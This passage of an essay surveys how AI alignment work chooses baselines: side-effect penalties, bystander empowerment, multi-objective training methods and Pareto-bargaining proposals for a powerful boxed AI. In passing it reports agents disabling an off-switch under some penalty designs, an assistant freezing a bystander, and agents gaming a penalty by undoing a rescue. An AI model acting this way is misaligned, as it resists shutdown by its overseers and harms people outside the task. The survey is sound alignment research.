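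Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised this into attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its real task. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(a) is the most reward the agent could still collect towards that goal after taking action a. The penalty compares a with the no-op:

λ × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(no-op)| / Σ Qᵢ(no-op),

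where λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals, worth 10 and 6 to it after a no-op. Pushing a crate into a corner, where the agent can't get it out, changes these values to 4 and 7. The differences are 6 and 1, so with λ = 0.67 the penalty is 0.67 × 7/16, or about 0.29. Walking round the crate takes a little time and changes the values to 9.5 and 6, for a penalty of about 0.02. If both routes lead to the same reward, the agent should walk round.

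Turner and colleagues chose the auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. A crate in a corner interferes with many different goals, so a random selection is likely to include some of them. The designer therefore doesn't need to know in advance which side effects to forbid.

The AUP penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, unlike the Pareto rule, which counts only losses. This matters when doing nothing would lead to the agent's shutdown. By disabling its off-switch, the agent can achieve more than it could after a no-op, so a penalty on losses alone would permit disabling the switch, while AUP penalises it heavily.

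Turner and colleagues tested several versions of the penalty. The versions in the table all avoided pushing a crate into a corner and bumping into a person, but they differed on three other tests.

| Version of the penalty | Lets a pallet reach a person | Leaves a rescued vase safe | Leaves the off-switch alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Starting state as baseline | No | Yes | No |
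| Inaction since the start as baseline | Yes | No | Yes |
| Counts only losses of ability | Yes | Yes | No |

The off-switch results depend on design details. When Krakovna and colleagues ran the same test, agents with the starting-state baseline did not disable the switch, probably because doing so was irreversible.

A cautious enough AUP agent never finishes its task. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal after that, so the penalty for finishing is λ. Finishing a task worth 1 gives a net reward of 1 − λ. If λ is greater than 1, the agent does better by avoiding the goal, because a no-op has no penalty.

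Later researchers have kept much of this design. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent is running, which gives formal guarantees about how often violations occur. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly tested language-model agents for side effects instead of penalising side effects in training. One such test simulates the agent's tools so that dangerous actions do no harm.

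### When doing nothing is dangerous

Krakovna and colleagues define the no-op as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Doing nothing is usually harmless in a grid world, but if the agent is driving a car on a winding road, the car will crash. They point out that the agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also spill in the crash.

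The Pareto rule would have the same problem in moving traffic, where the no-op can lead to a crash. Passengers would prefer almost any manoeuvre to a crash, so a reckless one could count as a Pareto improvement. If every manoeuvre made someone worse off than the no-op would, perhaps because a pedestrian would be safer if the car left the road, a car following the rule would crash.

A better default for a car is to follow the road or pull over safely. But designers have to work out the default separately for each task. A robot arm can often stop, for example, while an aircraft has to keep flying. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that a safe default that doesn't depend on the task is hard to define.

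Another possibility is to hand control to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, for agents that can delegate any decision to a human. The baseline is the agent's expected performance if it always delegated. For a self-driving car, this is a sensible default as long as the driver is awake and ready to take over.

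The same paper distinguishes two uses of a baseline. Work on side effects uses it as a reference point for measuring how much the agent changes its environment, but it can also be a standard for judging how well the agent performs. A crash is a bad baseline for either purpose, because compared with a crash, the spilled coffee doesn't count as a side effect and terrible driving looks good.

### Side effects on other people

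The penalties described so far protect the agent's own ability to reach states or pursue goals. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) instead measure the empowerment of a bystander who shares a space with the agent and its user. Empowerment is roughly how much the bystander's own actions affect what happens next. A bystander may lose empowerment even if every state remains reachable, because reaching some states may now depend on what others do.

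Their experiments use five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and bystander each try to reach a series of goal squares, while an assistant learns to help the user. One type of assistant tries to increase the user's empowerment, and another infers the user's current goal and helps the user reach it. Yang and colleagues generated 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under the reference policy.

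| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's empowerment | Helps with the inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The large difference in the last row seems to come from how each assistant treats the bystander's movements. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant freezes the bystander to stop it interfering with the user. The other assistant has less reason to freeze the bystander, because it already expects random movement when it calculates the user's future options.

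The reference policy in these experiments, called "no assistance", is an assistant that acts at random rather than one that does nothing. This affects what counts as harm. In one layout the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box there because moving it wouldn't help the user. An assistant that did nothing would also leave it there, so the bystander loses nothing relative to a no-op baseline. But a random assistant will sometimes move the box by accident, so the bystander is worse off with the trained assistant than with the random one. Yang and colleagues call this a harm of omission.

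They also tried training the assistant on the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the user-focused assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward, so the change is not a Pareto improvement on the user-focused assistant. The user might still be better off than with no assistant.

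These are simple simulations, and the bystander never learns to work around the assistant. Still, they show that an agent can cause harm without breaking anything. A penalty on the agent's own lost options could easily miss this kind of harm.

### Training on several objectives

A language model may have to give answers that are correct, clear and short. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each of these objectives has a gradient, the direction of change in the parameters that improves it fastest. For a small change, the improvement in an objective is the dot product of the change and the objective's gradient, which we calculate by multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results.

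The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri proposed in 2009, looks for a change that improves every objective. It finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients and moves the parameters in that direction. Suppose a model has two parameters and two objectives, with gradients (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87). These are equally long, so their shortest average is the midpoint, (0.25, 0.43). Its dot product with each gradient is about 0.25, so both objectives improve. If the gradients are instead (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the objectives are directly opposed. The midpoint is then (0, 0), so the algorithm takes the no-op and leaves the parameters unchanged.

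Adding the gradients instead can make an objective worse. For example, if the gradients are (3, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87), their sum is (2.5, 0.87). The dot product of this sum with the second gradient is −0.49, so the second objective would get worse. MGDA would move in the direction (0.17, 0.70), which improves both objectives.

MGDA also stops if any objective's gradient is zero, even if another objective could still improve. The Nash product has a similar problem, because an indifferent stakeholder's gain of zero makes the product zero for every option.

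*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) uses the Nash formula to choose the update. Its method, Nash-MTL, treats each objective as a bargaining party and the objective's improvement as that party's utility. The disagreement point, which is the outcome if bargaining fails, is an update of zero. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023), which lets some objectives count for more than others, explains that a zero update means keeping the current parameters and ending the training.

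Nash-MTL picks the update with the largest product of improvements among all updates up to a fixed length. It does this by adding the gradients with weights αᵢ that satisfy

αᵢ = 1 / (improvement in objective i).

*Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same equation to combine specialised parts of a neural network, and the disagreement point is again to make no change.

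The two methods can choose quite different updates. With gradients of (3, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87), an MGDA step of length 1 is (0.24, 0.97), and each objective improves by about 0.72. A Nash-MTL step of the same length is (0.5, 0.87), which improves the objectives by 1.5 and 0.5. The product of the improvements is 0.75, compared with 0.52 under MGDA. If we measure the first objective in units three times as large, its gradient becomes (1, 0). Nash-MTL keeps the same direction, because Nash's solution doesn't depend on the units used for each objective, but MGDA's direction changes.

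### Objectives that get worse anyway

Both methods should improve every objective if the gradients are exact and the steps are tiny, but real training uses larger steps and estimates the gradients from samples. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) tested how well nine established methods, including MGDA and Nash-MTL, work for language models.

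In their main experiment, they trained three models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. The objectives were accuracy, clarity and conciseness, each scored from 0 to 1. They trained each model with ten methods, including one of their own, for a total of 30 runs. They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell substantially from its peak while another improved. This happened in 19 runs, and accuracy was the objective that fell every time.

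Of these 19 runs, 18 involved the two Qwen2.5 models. On both, accuracy fell by at least 0.10 from its peak under every established method except one, which failed to learn. The largest drop was 0.42, under MGDA. But on a newer Qwen3 model, only a simple weighted sum of the rewards caused interference. A method's success on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

Some of the drop could have come from the general instability of this kind of training. To check, Lu and Jiang trained one of the Qwen2.5 models on accuracy alone. It finished with an accuracy of 0.535, compared with 0.359 when they trained it on a weighted sum of all three objectives. It also fell 0.059 from its peak, instead of 0.141. So most of the drop came from training on the objectives together.

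Lu and Jiang propose that an objective tends to improve when answers with a high combined score also score well on that objective. Brevity is easy to learn, so it can dominate the combined score and leave a harder objective behind. In a test on summarising news articles, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens (words or parts of words) to about four and left out most of the content. This explanation covers only a single training step and didn't predict every decline.

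Whether training made the model worse also depends on the baseline. Lu and Jiang measure how far accuracy fell from its peak. Compared instead with the untrained model, the Qwen2.5 model trained on the weighted sum gained 0.34 in accuracy and 0.96 in clarity, but its conciseness fell from the maximum of 1 to about 0.96. A strict Pareto rule with the untrained model as its baseline would reject the trained model despite its large gains, because its answers had become slightly longer.

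Lu and Jiang's method raises an objective's weight when that objective seems to be falling behind. In its most cautious setting, it increased final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, but conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. This may be a good trade, but the Pareto rule would forbid it.

### A competitive equilibrium as the disagreement point

Nash-MTL uses the current parameters as the fallback, so the baseline moves after every update. Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2026), in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA*, use what the objectives would achieve without cooperation. Their method has two phases:

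1. It divides the parameters into blocks, one for each objective, and adjusts each block to improve only its own objective. This continues until the model is close to a Nash equilibrium, where no objective can do better through a change to its own block alone.
2. It records how well each objective does there and uses those results as a fixed disagreement point. It then adjusts all the parameters together to increase the product of the gains.

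This resembles the case of Jane, who first spends her savings as each of her two moral theories separately recommends, then looks for an option that both rank higher. An equilibrium can be wasteful, which leaves room for improvement. But the second phase uses a smoothed version of Nash's formula that doesn't strictly prevent an objective from falling below its fallback.

Foglia and colleagues tested the method on a small neural network that approximates the solution to an equation from fluid dynamics. The three objectives were the errors in three regions, and they repeated each test with ten random seeds. At the largest of three initial step sizes, the total error averaged 1.15, compared with 1.22 for the best competing method. The difference is small given how much the results varied between seeds, and the competitor did better in one region. At the smallest step size the gap was much wider,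 with 1.33 for the new method and 2.09 for the competitor. However, the new method's first phase always used its own, larger step size, which may explain part of its advantage.

The experiment also didn't include Nash-MTL, so we can't tell from it whether an equilibrium is a better disagreement point than a zero update. Foglia and colleagues also report better images from a small image generator, but they haven't yet tested the method on large models.

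### Objectives are not stakeholders

Bargaining is in some ways easier with objectives than with people. An objective can't misreport its gradient or threaten to block an update, so private values and strategic threats aren't a problem. But an objective also can't be wronged, just as free time can't be wronged when a worker compares jobs. So a developer who would accept slightly longer answers in return for more correct ones has little reason to reject every update that makes answers less concise.

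The developer also decides what the objectives are. If she adds a second, nearly identical measure of conciseness, Nash-MTL will give conciseness more influence, even though nobody cares about it more than before. A bystander in a shared space, by contrast, exists whether or not the developer includes her in the calculation.

Some training objectives do represent people's interests. If a model becomes worse at keeping medical records private, patients may be harmed, and they could reasonably object that its better performance in mathematics doesn't compensate them. Their objection would rest on their right to privacy, which they would have even if the developer had never made privacy a training objective.

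## Proposals for an AI that makes only Pareto improvements

Some AI researchers have considered applying a Pareto test to an AI powerful enough to decide the future of everyone on Earth. Its stakeholders would be billions of people, some with very unusual values, and its designers would have to decide what "doing nothing" means for the AI.

### davidad's proposal

David Dalrymple, an AI researcher who writes as davidad, made one such proposal in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), which explains how an approach called Safeguarded AI would deal with 13 problems. People would keep a very capable AI in a sealed computing environment and take from it only plans for limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. A plan could leave the environment only with a proof that it meets a safety specification that people had checked beforehand.

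The last problem concerns "pivotal processes", uses of AI on a large enough scale to end the period of greatest danger. davidad argues that anyone who proposes one has an ethical duty to make it "as close as possible" to a fair Pareto improvement for all citizens, both in the citizens' own judgement and on an impersonal measure of well-being. He adds that this also matters in practice, because the engineers and governments involved need to feel good about the work and cooperate without hiding their goals.

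All stakeholders would submit their own models of the world and their own specifications, even if these conflict. The system would then look for the Nash bargaining solution, with the random dictator policy as the disagreement point.

The list also uses inaction as a baseline. The easiest plan for a task might involve taking far more control than the task needs. To discourage this, davidad would lower a plan's score for moving the world away from the course it would follow if no powerful AI acted. This is a forecast baseline, but it covers the whole course of events instead of each person's well-being.

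Such a penalty can backfire, as it did when agents put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. If the forecast is that a farmer will plant wheat, the AI could reduce its penalty by stopping her from switching to barley. davidad proposes making the AI's model deeply uncertain about human decisions, with a range of probabilities like the one in Bewley's theory. The AI then can't tell which crop she would have planted without it, and pushing her towards either might take her further from that choice. It should leave her alone, because that best limits the largest possible departure.

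A commenter asked how anyone could measure the distance between two courses of events. Whatever the AI does to supply clean water will have endless side effects, just as a trip to the shops does in MacAskill and Mogensen's argument. The penalty has to allow those effects and still rule out propaganda, and the list doesn't define a measure that would do both.

### Bargaining with people who want others punished

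The random dictator fallback also appears in a version of "coherent extrapolated volition", an idea from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an AI with this goal would do what people would want if they knew everything it knew, had considered all the arguments and understood themselves better. For example, if a friend asks for orange juice and the fridge contains only lemonade, you might bring her the lemonade, because she would probably have asked for it if she had known. The AI would act only where most people's extrapolated wishes agree, so it might prevent human extinction but let people choose their own pizza toppings.

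People may still disagree after this reflection. In the 2016 parliamentary version, each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate over what the AI should do. They bargain as if a randomly drawn vote will decide the outcome, although it won't. This assumption makes the random dictator point the fallback. Otherwise, a united majority of 51% could do anything it liked to the other 49%.

Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) points out that this fallback gives extra power to people who want to hurt others. He imagines a few fanatics who think everyone else is a heretic and want the AI to hurt heretics as much as possible. The other delegates want to avoid any chance of this, so they agree to vote for a milder punishment if the fanatics will do the same. The milder punishment can still be horrific if the AI could think of something much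 worse. There is no doubt that the fanatics would carry out their threat.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to Arbital in 2023. Suppose 1% of people would create Hell for everyone else, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If nothing is worth 0 and Heaven 1, and everyone outside this group would choose Heaven for all, an ordinary person's fallback is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

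She would therefore prefer an outcome worth 0, in which the 1% take the entire future and leave her nothing. If Hell were 1,000 times as bad, her fallback would be worth −9.01, and she would accept a good deal of actual punishment to avoid it. Yudkowsky called this a "more-than-sufficient reason" not to use a random dictator as the baseline.

One commenter argued that true fanatics are rare, and that future minds designed for well-being might be capable of happiness as intense as their suffering. If Hell were only as bad as Heaven is good, the ordinary person's fallback would be 0.98, and the fanatics could extract very little. Cederborg replied that whoever most wants to hurt others would still have the greatest advantage in any population. This is true, but how much such people gain depends on how many of them there are and how much harm the AI could do.

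Cederborg and Chi (2024) note in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* that the flaw went unnoticed for years. Nick Bostrom originally proposed the parliament for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right, and few people believe in a theory that calls for other theories to suffer. But among billions of people, some will certainly want others to suffer.

### A minimum for everyone

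In April 2024 Cederborg raised this objection to davidad's list. davidad replied that the random dictator could choose only among the available Pareto improvements, measured against a world with no superintelligence. Torturing heretics would leave them worse off than in that world, so no dictator could choose it.

The proposal therefore has two reference points. The world without superintelligence determines which options are acceptable, and the random dictator point is the fallback when the delegates bargain over those options. Every acceptable option leaves each person at least as well off as they would be without superintelligence, so any lottery over those options does too.

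In Yudkowsky's example, let 0 now be the value of a world without superintelligence. A fanatic who wins the draw can no longer create Hell, and the worst he can do is leave everyone else at 0. If the other 99% can still choose Heaven for all, an ordinary person's fallback rises from −0.01 to 0.99. But they can choose Heaven only if the fanatics don't count other people's happiness as a loss.

Cederborg answered that some people would. He describes Gregg and Jeff, who are both deeply committed to punishing heretics but disagree about who is a heretic. Every person is a heretic to at least one of them. If the AI improves anyone's life, Gregg or Jeff will consider the outcome worse than having no superintelligence, and if it punishes anyone, that person will be worse off. No option is a Pareto improvement, for the same reason that two completely opposed stakeholders can block every option in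 a smaller group.

This works only if Gregg and Jeff are both extremely committed. If either would tolerate a happy heretic in exchange for more influence over the distant future, an improvement might exist. But the population needs to contain only two people this committed.

Leaving them out of the calculation creates a different problem, which Cederborg illustrates with two stakeholders. Bob wants heretics to suffer and thinks half of all people are heretics. Dave is an altruist who wants people's lives to be as good as possible on average. Suppose everyone's life would be worth 1 without superintelligence. An AI could raise the non-heretics to 9 and lower the heretics to −5. Dave accepts because the average rises to 2, and Bob accepts because the heretics suffer. If everyone would instead be at −1 without superintelligence, Dave would accept even if the heretics fell to −10. The heretics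 have no protection because they are not stakeholders.

### Twenty cakes

Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) claims that whatever a powerful AI does, including nothing, will make somebody worse off. A commenter answered with a counterexample. In it, nine heretics and one fanatic have one cake each, and an AI can make 20 more cakes and can torture people. A heretic's utility is the cake she gets minus the torture she suffers. The fanatic's utility is his own cake, plus the heretics' torture, minus the cake that goes to heretics.

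Suppose the AI gives the fanatic 11 cakes and each heretic one. Each heretic gains 1 point and the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2, so this is a Pareto improvement. Giving everyone two cakes is not, because the fanatic would lose 16 points. The commenter admitted that the first division isn't especially fair, but thought it better than what the parliament would produce without a Pareto constraint.

Giving the fanatic 11 cakes and each heretic one is also the Nash solution if all ten bargain from a fallback of no AI and can divide the cakes as they like. If the heretics receive H cakes in total, shared equally, the fanatic gains 20 − 2H and each heretic gains H/9. The product of the ten gains is largest at H = 9. If the fanatic cared only about his own cake, each person would get two cakes. His spite raises his share from two cakes to 11, even though torture is ruled out. The table shows the effect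 of other levels of spite, measured by how many of his own cakes the fanatic would give up to keep one from a heretic.

| Cakes he would give up | Fanatic's cakes | Each heretic's cakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 15.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 18.2 | 0.2 |

Cederborg predicts something similar for any group small enough to have a Pareto improvement. He thinks people who are almost impossible to bribe would dominate the outcome.

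The counterexample works because the fanatic can be compensated for each cake that goes to a heretic with another cake for himself. Cederborg replied by describing a Bob who cannot be compensated. This Bob believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and that an AI which fails in this duty is unethical. He would rather have no AI than let an unethical one determine the fate of the world, whatever it gave him.

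We can represent this by subtracting a number M from the fanatic's utility whenever an AI that doesn't punish heretics is in charge. The division of 11 cakes and nine is then worth 2 − M to him, so it fails if M is more than 2. If M is more than 20, even giving him all the cakes is not enough. A superintelligence could offer much more than cake, so M would have to outweigh anything it could give him. But M need not be infinite, since Bob may reach a point where more wealth hardly matters to him.

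Cederborg's argument requires one person who insists on a punishment and another who would refuse it whatever they were offered in return. If Bob were satisfied with a mild punishment, and each heretic would accept it in exchange for a cake, the AI could arrange that.

### Whether Bob could change his mind

The commenter first objected that heretics already go unpunished, so an AI that also leaves them unpunished makes nothing worse. Cederborg replied that Bob objects to having an unethical AI decide humanity's future, which would be a change for the worse in Bob's view even though heretics go unpunished either way.

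The commenter then suggested that the AI could build a successor that is unable to punish anyone, and so has no duty to. Or it could create many AIs of roughly human ability, each improving the world without determining its fate. But in Bob's view, creating a successor that cannot punish is morally the same as refusing to punish, and replacing itself with many weaker AIs would also determine the fate of the world.

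Bob's values might also change under extrapolation, once he knew all the facts and had considered every argument. The commenter put the chance of this at 20%, the chance of an improvement compatible with his values at 50%, and the chance that the delegates would find some ingenious solution at 80%. Overall, the commenter estimated a 20% chance that no Pareto improvement exists. If the three possibilities were independent, the chance that none of them holds would be only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 8%, but the commenter warned that the numbers were neither stable nor precise.

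Cederborg thought that Bob's values would be stable because they don't depend on a chain of reasoning. Many people think that someone who commits a murder remains a murderer whatever good he does later. Bob's judgment of an AI that fails to punish is just as direct. Even a proof that morality is objective and conflicts with his values might not change what he wants.

It also isn't enough for one particular Bob to change his mind. If one person in a million were like him, there would be about 8,000 such people. Even if reflection changed each one's mind with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others, there would be a 99.97% chance that at least one remained unchanged. The commenter's 20% makes more sense as the chance of a discovery that would change all their minds at once, such as a moral truth that no informed person could reject.

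Cederborg also argued that ingenuity would not help. If one person demands something that another refuses, a cleverer AI will only become more certain that nothing is acceptable to both. An AI with the Pareto rule built into its goal has no separate reason to look for a way around the rule. If the delegates could use tricks to add options, the fanatics could use them too, and the heretics might lose the protection the rule was supposed to give them.

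### The AI's own inaction as the baseline

The commenter eventually agreed that Bob's argument works against davidad's baseline. If the AI does nothing, a superintelligence exists and has not punished anyone, which Bob considers worse than a world without superintelligence. So even doing nothing fails the Pareto test. The canal association had the same problem when it used the present as the baseline for a silting canal.

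The commenter proposed using what would happen if the AI did nothing as the baseline. The AI exists in that baseline, so nobody can reject a plan merely because the AI exists. Stakeholders would also have to consider what its creators, or somebody else, would try next if it did nothing. Doing nothing can never fail the Pareto test, since it is the baseline.

Cederborg responded with Bob2, who differs from Bob only in that he doesn't think a machine that never acts is in charge of anything, so he has no objection to an idle AI. But once the AI acts without punishing heretics, he thinks an unethical AI is in charge and would rather it had stayed idle. None of the AI's possible actions is a Pareto improvement on this baseline either. The commenter found Bob2 less convincing than Bob and no longer thought the baseline was the biggest problem.

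Making the baseline worse doesn't necessarily make any option acceptable to everyone. When silt threatened the canal, the lower forecast did make all three routes acceptable. But Cederborg imagines a baseline in which the AI makes everyone feel as if they are on fire for as long as it can. Relieving anyone's pain would still help someone whom Gregg or Jeff considers a heretic, so if both are rigid enough, at least one of them will block it.

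The commenter called such preferences pathological and cited survey figures to show that milder forms are not rare. More than 16% of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. More than 20% said they would take a punch so that someone they disliked would receive two. However, respondents could agree with these statements without suffering any harm, so we can't tell from the figures how many people would really accept it.

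Perhaps the AI could ignore any wish for other people to suffer, as Harsanyi recommended. Cederborg replies with an example of two believers in ancient Egyptian religion who wish nobody any harm. Intef wants to use some old stones to rebuild a Middle Kingdom temple, while Ahmose wants to use them to rebuild the New Kingdom temple that replaced it. Suppose that if the AI does nothing, someone else will eventually launch an AI that kills everyone and destroys the stones. Each man would rather lose the stones in what he regards as an accident than see a capable AI fail to rebuild the right temple. Any action would therefore be worse than doing nothing for at least one of them, so the AI does nothing and everyone dies.

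Cederborg's point is that the strict Pareto rule lets one person on each side who would choose extinction over the wrong temple decide for everybody else. He doesn't claim that many people would make that choice, and it is hard to believe that they would. davidad's original wording, "as close as possible", avoids this problem because it allows a plan to fall short for a few people. But someone then has to say how much it may fall short and for whom, and the heretics could be the ones who lose.

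### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg's remedy is to give each person meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts. His 2023 post suggests a rule for the parliament under which the AI considers a preference about Steve only if it counts as concern for Steve's well-being, or if Steve would approve of the AI considering it.

In the cake example, the AI would count only the fanatic's wish for his own cake and ignore his wishes about the heretics' cake and torture, because the heretics wouldn't approve of them. The Nash solution would then give everyone two more cakes. Gregg and Jeff would likewise no longer be able to block improvements in other people's lives.

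Cederborg considers this influence necessary for safety but far from sufficient. He argues that an AI designed to do what a group wants cannot provide it. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* gives the example of Dave, who enjoys cracking his knuckles and wants to keep enjoying it. Everyone else wants the AI to make him stop enjoying it, and there are no other disagreements. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, while one that gives him influence over preferences about himself will leave him alone.

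Unlike Harsanyi's approach, this rule doesn't require an outsider to judge whether a preference is malicious, because the person it concerns can reject it whatever the motive. One gap is that a fanatic who sincerely believes punishment will save a heretic's soul could describe it as concern for her well-being. Cederborg says that any common-sense reading would exclude this, but the designers would have to define that reading. Another gap is that a violent man might refuse to let the AI consider his neighbours' wish to have him restrained. They would have to express it as a preference about their own safety, and the AI would need some way to settle the conflict.

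The rule doesn't help with the temple either. Intef's and Ahmose's preferences concern stones, so nobody has a special right to reject them. If the AI also followed the strict Pareto rule, the two men could still block every option.

### Boundaries and other fallbacks

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, has suggested basing the fallback on boundaries, such as a person's skin or the limits of their control over their own affairs. If the parties fail to agree, each still keeps whatever lies within their boundaries. Critch thought we might regard people as having agreed to this fallback acausally, meaning that each could work out what the others would accept without communicating with them.

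Cederborg objected that no such agreement is possible if the group includes Gregg and Jeff, because neither would accept a default in which heretics are safe. This is a good objection if the fallback gets its authority from everyone's agreement. But one could also defend the fallback as a matter of rights, in which case Gregg's refusal makes no difference. It would then be an entitlement baseline, and its defenders would need to explain where the boundaries lie and why people are entitled to them.

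davidad's list uses boundaries as a direct limit on what a plan may do. It includes respect for people's "natural boundaries" among the safety criteria that a plan has to meet. This could protect a heretic without giving Gregg a veto over her happiness, because her happiness doesn't cross any boundary of his.

Another proposal for combining many people's preferences derives each person's fallback from smaller groups. It removes each member in turn and works out the best outcome for those who remain. The person's fallback is the lowest payoff they would get in any of these cases. In the proposal's example, n people each want to exist, and one more person wants as few of them as possible to exist. If the fallback were a world without people, that one person would veto every change. Under the proposed method, each of the n people exists with probability n/(n + 1).

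With ten such people, that probability is about 91%. One hostile person can no longer block everything, but each of the others still faces a 9% risk of not existing. If they are all alive today, this is not a Pareto improvement on the present. The method limits the influence of a hostile preference but doesn't remove it, whereas Cederborg's rule would ignore that preference unless the people it concerns approved.

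Any of these fallbacks may differ from what the parties could get without a deal. One commenter pointed out that a government with a powerful army will compare an agreement with what it could take by force. That government may refuse to build an AI that bargains from a fairer starting point, just as farm 1 would reject a deal worth less than it could get by leaving the association.

### When no option is acceptable

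If a boxed AI of the kind davidad describes took the no-op, presumably no plan would leave the box. He says much the same about plans that the system can't prove safe enough, and calls this failure "a flop rather than a foom", where a "foom" is a runaway AI. The people in charge would still have the problem they wanted the AI to solve. Davidad also lists the danger that someone else will deploy an unsafe superintelligence first, and an AI that offers no plan does nothing to prevent this.

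The consequences are harder to predict if the AI already has a job. Cederborg asks what would happen if someone built a gatekeeper AI on definitions that made the set of Pareto improvements empty. Suppose its job is to stop other people from building dangerous AI. If the no-op means taking no further action, the AI will let every dangerous project through. If the no-op means continuing to enforce the existing restrictions, the AI might block every project indefinitely, including ones that almost everybody wants. The canal association faced the same ambiguity when doing nothing meant leaving the pump running.

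The commenter thought that if extrapolated volition turned out to be unworkable, the important thing was to fail without creating an AI that tortures people. An idle AI meets that standard, but its builders may not leave it idle. Cederborg and Chi argue that even a coalition with an AI that can hold back all competitors may feel pressed for time. Its members might fear an election that could break up the coalition, or expect their values to become less popular. They could then launch an autonomous AI with the best goal proposed so far, even if nobody had examined it carefully.
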